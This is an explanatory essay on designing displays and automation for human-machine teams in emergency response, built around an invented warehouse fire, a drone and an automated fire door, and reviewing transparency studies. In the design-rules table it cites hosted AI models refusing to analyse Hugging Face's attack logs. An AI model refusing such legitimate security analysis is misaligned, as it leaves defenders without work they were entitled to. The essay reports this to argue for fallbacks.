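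A firefighter's pause at a doorway works as a signal because the commander can see the doorway and knows what the pause means. She would miss it if she were watching a tablet two streets away, and she could misread it if the firefighter had only stopped to adjust a glove. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that people who are new to a system may struggle with such unspoken signals.

Neither side has designed a screen for the warehouse, but their principles suggest different ones:

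| Information | Following Endsley | Following Stanton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search crew's position | The same position on every display that needs it | A bay number for the commander, a direction and distance for the hose crew |
| Toxic gas | The same warning for everyone at risk, with its consequences for each role | The reading for the firefighter, "crew at risk" for the commander |
| What colleagues know | A filter that opens a view of another member's picture | A list of who holds which information, so that people know whom to ask |

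The two approaches overlap a good deal. Endsley also wants a separate display for each role, and in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* she replies that her critics misread her model. Salmon, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, defends the distributed view by asking who needs what information, when and in what format, a question Endsley could accept. In the frigate operations rooms that Stanton and colleagues studied, the officers directing the battle had access to 20 external radio circuits, which shows why teams shouldn't try to share everything.

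The disagreement matters more after an accident than during one. Salmon argues that systems, not individuals, lose awareness, and that investigators should look for information that failed to pass between people and machines. He mentions an automated vehicle that detected an obstacle but didn't alert its operator, though he doesn't identify the software. This is a good way to find the cause of an accident, but it doesn't help a commander discover during a fire that her map is wrong.

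The location of the team's own people, the authority to act and the condition of shared equipment should be identical, not just compatible, on every screen that shows them. In the warehouse rehearsal, the commander and the hose crew's leader placed the search crew in different bays, and each picture could seem adequate for that person's job until a door closed. The National Academies committee cites several studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance. Those studies don't show that sharing more information caused the better results, and the committee says researchers still need to find out how much awareness people and AI systems should share.

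### Ten requirements for a machine on the team

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people do for one another when they work together. Each challenge is something that designers would have to build into a machine. The right-hand column applies them to the warehouse:

| Challenge | What it would mean at the warehouse |
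|---|---|
| 1. Basic compact | The drone announces that it can no longer do its job |
| 2. Adequate models | The dispatch agent can detect that the hose crew is in difficulty |
| 3. Predictability | The crews can tell in advance when a door will close |
| 4. Directability | The commander can hold a door open or stop the agent |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | The agent displays what it will do next |
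| 6. Interpreting signals | The agent treats "we're pulling out" as a reason to keep the gate clear |
| 7. Goal negotiation | The agent can give up the fastest route if an ambulance needs the road |
| 8. Collaboration | The agent's plan stays open to changes while it is carrying it out |
| 9. Attention management | The drone reports the burning racking without listing every heater |
| 10. Cost control | The commander doesn't have to answer six messages to hold one door |

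Putting information on a shared screen meets few of these requirements. During an Army exercise the researchers observed, an important event appeared on a large common display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check.

Aircraft automation can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the pilots, who may discover the problem only when the automation nears its limit. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that such alarms tend to sound either too late or too early and too often.

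One recommendation for making machines easier to direct is to set limits that people can change during an operation without rewriting the software. For example, a commander could stop a dispatch agent from sending vehicles through the south gate for the next ten minutes.

The ten challenges come from theory and observation, and the paper, now more than twenty years old, doesn't test whether meeting them makes a team safer. Language models have made some of the challenges easier, since an agent can now discuss its goals in ordinary speech. But the paper also warned that a more adaptable machine may be less predictable, which applies well to the dispatch agent.

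### Observe, predict and direct

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic requirements: people must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, expand these into three requirements that apply to people as well as machines:

- **Observability:** members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and of what each knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
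- **Predictability:** members' actions are predictable enough for others to rely on them when planning their own.
- **Directability:** members can influence each other, whether through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Their method turns these requirements into a design. For each part of a task, the designer asks whether the machine can do it alone and who could help. A dependency is "hard" if the machine can't manage without help, and "soft" if help would only make it more reliable or efficient. For a fire door, the analysis might look like this:

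| Part of the task | Can the controller do it alone? | Who could help? | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect smoke | Usually, though steam can fool it | A nearby crew leader (soft) | A way to report steam |
| Check that nobody is beyond the door | No | The search crew, by tag or radio (hard) | Crew positions sent to the controller, and a warning to the crew before the door moves |
| Close the door | Yes, unless something blocks it | Anyone at the door (soft) | A sensor that reports the door's real position, and a button to hold it open |

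An engineer who checked only whether the motor and smoke detector worked would miss the second row. Any remedy can also create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog and then needs a way to tell it where to go. At the warehouse, a controller that receives crew positions depends on the tags, so somebody has to know when the tags stop working.

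Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so Johnson and colleagues don't recommend sharing as much as possible. They used their method in a simulated disaster-robot competition with 26 teams, which shows that engineers can apply it. But the competition compared whole teams, so its results can't show how much the method contributed.

Coactive design also takes effort. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, compared it with fixed levels of automation in workshops with military officers. They conclude that fixed levels suit simple, stable situations and coactive design suits complex, changing ones, but their ratings only partly support this. For a complex situation, they rate coordination as "medium" with coactive design and "high" with fixed levels, although coactive design has the lower cost. They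 call the ratings preliminary, and no experiment has confirmed them.

### Does it help to show a machine's reasons?

Transparency means showing the operator a machine's goal, the reasons for its recommendation and the predicted outcome. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested transparency with 131 students. In each of 200 simulated missions, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles after a program recommended one. The researchers set the program to be right 75 per cent of the time, so the study did not test a learned model.

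For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had factored in and their predicted effect on each vehicle. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

About half of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These labels had no overall benefit. When the program was less confident, the students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer to decide. Showing people that a machine is unsure can make them more cautious without helping them tell whether it is wrong.

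The benefit of the fuller display was smaller in a later study from the same research group. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that was right 80 per cent of the time. The first of its two experiments had 73 participants. Fuller information made decisions faster but no more accurate. Letting people choose how much to see didn't help either. Participants given that choice asked for the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

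When the researchers combined their studies of this task, the fuller display improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. That is reasonable evidence for one laboratory task. But they also report that transparency doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of time pressure or a second task, both of which a commander faces at a fire.

Reasons may also be of little use without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which extra information improved decisions only when the program also recommended a vehicle. But the nurses in the experiment Reed summarised did better when the AI explained the data without recommending anything. The tasks were very different, so a designer would have to test versions with and without recommendations on the people who will use them.

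### When an explanation makes people less careful

A clear explanation can also make people agree with a machine when they shouldn't. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two of their earlier experiments in which transparency helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. In another group's experiment, people who saw more of the machine's reasoning rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

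An invented example shows how an average can hide this. A program gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Brief display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 12 |

People make more correct decisions overall with the fuller display than with the brief one, but they also follow two more wrong recommendations. The brief display may be safer if following a wrong recommendation means shutting a door on a crew.

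The program's reliability can affect how much an explanation helps, too. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two amounts of information and two levels of reliability. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, fuller information helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable program but not from the more reliable one. People may have stopped checking a program that was nearly always right. Emergency services would presumably buy the more reliable kind, so explanations may offer the least protection in the systems they use.

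Another problem is that explanations written by language models can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different explanations changed how much people relied on an AI's prediction but not how accurate their decisions were. People distinguished right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw no explanation. Those who saw the most persuasive version took much longer to respond, although response times varied widely. These times exclude the wait for the whole explanation to appear, so the total delay was longer.

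People also pay less attention to an explanation when they already agree with the AI. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. They spent much less time on the suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. If a commander and a drone's model both mistake a crew for fire, the commander is unlikely to find the error by reading the model's explanation.

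Sometimes explanations have no measurable effect on decisions. Eye-tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that people spent more time looking at the explanations and less looking at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations but did not accept more or fewer recommendations, and were no more confident. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers found an AI assistant's output easy to understand but said they were unlikely to change a decision because of it. Both studies show that designers can't judge a display by asking whether users like or understand it.

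The evidence supports showing brief reasons next to a recommendation when people have time to check them, but not relying on those reasons to catch a machine's mistakes. Tests of a display should measure how often people reject wrong advice as well as how often people are right overall.

### Design rules and the evidence behind them

The accidents in earlier sections suggest rules more specific than "be transparent". In the grades below, "tested" means an experiment compared people with and without the feature, "inferred" means its absence seems to have contributed to an accident, and "proposed" means researchers recommend it without either kind of evidence.

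| Rule | Grade | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show a machine's reasons beside its recommendation | Tested, with mixed results | The transparency experiments |
| Show when a source has failed | Inferred, with related tests | USS Gettysburg's new watch trusted a failing IFF system |
| Show the age and source of every identity | Inferred | Old IFF returns stayed on Gettysburg's screens |
| Keep "unknown" distinct from "hostile" | Inferred | Patriot's rules counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile |
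| Show who may act, and in which mode | Inferred | A Patriot command post apparently didn't realise its batteries were in automatic mode |
| Require acknowledgement of stop orders | Inferred | Gettysburg's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire |
| Limit how much an automatic action may remove at once | Inferred | AWS's failover took healthy servers out of service |
| Keep a fallback that needs no outside permission | Inferred | Hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs |
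| Record which other work suffers if an AI system fails | Proposed | National Academies |

An accident provides only limited evidence for adding a warning. An investigation can show that a crew lacked one, but not how many false warnings it would produce at other times. The related tests of failure warnings also leave a gap, because the prompts in the NASA-led wildfire simulation were about the drones, not the reliability of the information on the screen.

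Several of the rules need more precision before an engineer can build them.

The display should show the age of a track's position and the age of its identity separately, because the two can come from different equipment. Radar may have updated the position a second ago, while the last valid identity reply arrived four minutes ago. When a friendly identity gets too old, the display should say "formerly friendly, now unconfirmed". If it goes straight back to "unknown", the operator loses the best clue to what the track is.

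When a track doesn't reply, the display should label it unknown, not hostile, until other evidence suggests a threat. It should also distinguish a source that searched and found nothing from one that wasn't working.

The screen should name the person who can stop an action and state what happens if nobody answers, as in "Closes in 25 seconds unless the commander stops it." The label "Automatic" is too vague because it leaves out both facts.

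**Stop orders.** The machine should report that it has stopped, and not only that the order arrived, using a sensor that measures the result.

**Limits on removal.** At the warehouse, the controller might be allowed to close one door on its own but need the commander's consent to close every exit from a bay.

A backup, such as the printed chemical inventory in the warehouse rehearsal, can be worse than the main system as long as people can use it immediately.

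### One entry before and after

Suppose the search crew, four people in hot gear, is moving east through bay four. Their tags stopped updating three minutes ago, and the map still shows them in bay two. The drone detects them as a large heat source, and its learned model labels it as fire. That label triggers the rule-based controller for door 5, which will start to close in 25 seconds.

| Part of the entry | Before | After |
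|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fire | Unknown; drone's model suggests fire |
| Source and age | Not shown | Drone heat image only, 2 seconds old |
| Other evidence | Not shown | Smoke detector near the door: working, no smoke |
| Crew positions | Search crew in bay two | TAGS FAILED; search crew last seen in bay two 3 minutes ago |
| Action | Door 5 closing | Door 5 starts to close in 25 seconds unless stopped |
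| Who can stop it | Not shown | Commander, or anyone at the door button |
| After a stop order | "Sent" | "Received", then "Door 5 open", measured by a sensor |

With the old entry, the commander sees fire moving towards an open door and her crew safely in another bay. Letting the door close is sensible given what she sees, but it traps four people.

She reads the new entry in eight seconds. She notices that the tags have failed and realises that the crew could have walked from bay two to bay four in three minutes. The smoke detector also gives her a reason to doubt the drone. She sends the stop order at second 8, and it reaches the controller through the control room at second 18, seven seconds before the door would have moved. Then she radios the search crew, whose leader replies that they are in bay four and heading east.

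If the drone was right, the check delays closing the door. Suppose the crew instead answers at second 20 that it is still in bay two. The commander releases the door, her order arrives at second 30, and the door starts to close five seconds late. In a fast fire, that may be long enough for the flames to get through.

The new entry doesn't help if she is busy with another call, because the door still closes when nobody answers. To protect the crew in that case, the designer would have to change the controller as well as the screen. The controller could close a door only after a smoke detector confirmed the fire, rather than on the drone's label alone. In a real fire, the door would then close later whenever the drone detected flames before the smoke reached a detector.

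### What the rules cost

The fuller entry is easy to read on its own, but a tablet may show 30 tracks, and at six lines each the commander would face 180 lines. Showing the details only when something is wrong reduces the clutter, but the software then has to detect the problem. The National Academies committee suggests filters that people can turn on and off. Because the students seldom chose the fuller display, the tablet should show automatically when a source has failed.

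Failure warnings can also become a nuisance. If 40 tags and sensors each lose contact briefly once an hour, the commander gets a warning every 90 seconds on average. The software could wait until a source has been silent for ten seconds, which would remove most of these warnings. But in the example above, she had only 15 seconds to send a stop order that would arrive in time, and a ten-second delay would use up most of that. Designers could set a shorter delay for the tags of a crew near a closing door than for a thermometer in an empty office.

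Acknowledgements also take time, and a commander who must confirm every routine message has less attention for urgent ones. Stop orders and changes of authority should get a reply, but routine position updates usually don't need one.

A shared picture can also spread a mistake faster than separate ones. Suppose the commander mishears the radio and labels a real fire "search crew". Every tablet changes at once, and the hose crew turns its water away. Keeping the drone's original label beside hers would let others see the conflict. The display should also count sources instead of reports, because five tablets that repeat one drone's label provide no more evidence than the drone alone. An attacker could spread errors the same way by altering the data at its source, and the National Academies committee lists detecting such attacks among the problems that still need research.

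One protection is to ask people for their own observations before they see the shared label. The hose crew's leader could report what she sees in the corridor before looking at her tablet. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* used a similar two-step arrangement and raises the possibility that it also makes people distrust good advice. The extra step would also take some of the seconds before the door closes, so it better suits slower decisions, such as where to send the next crew.
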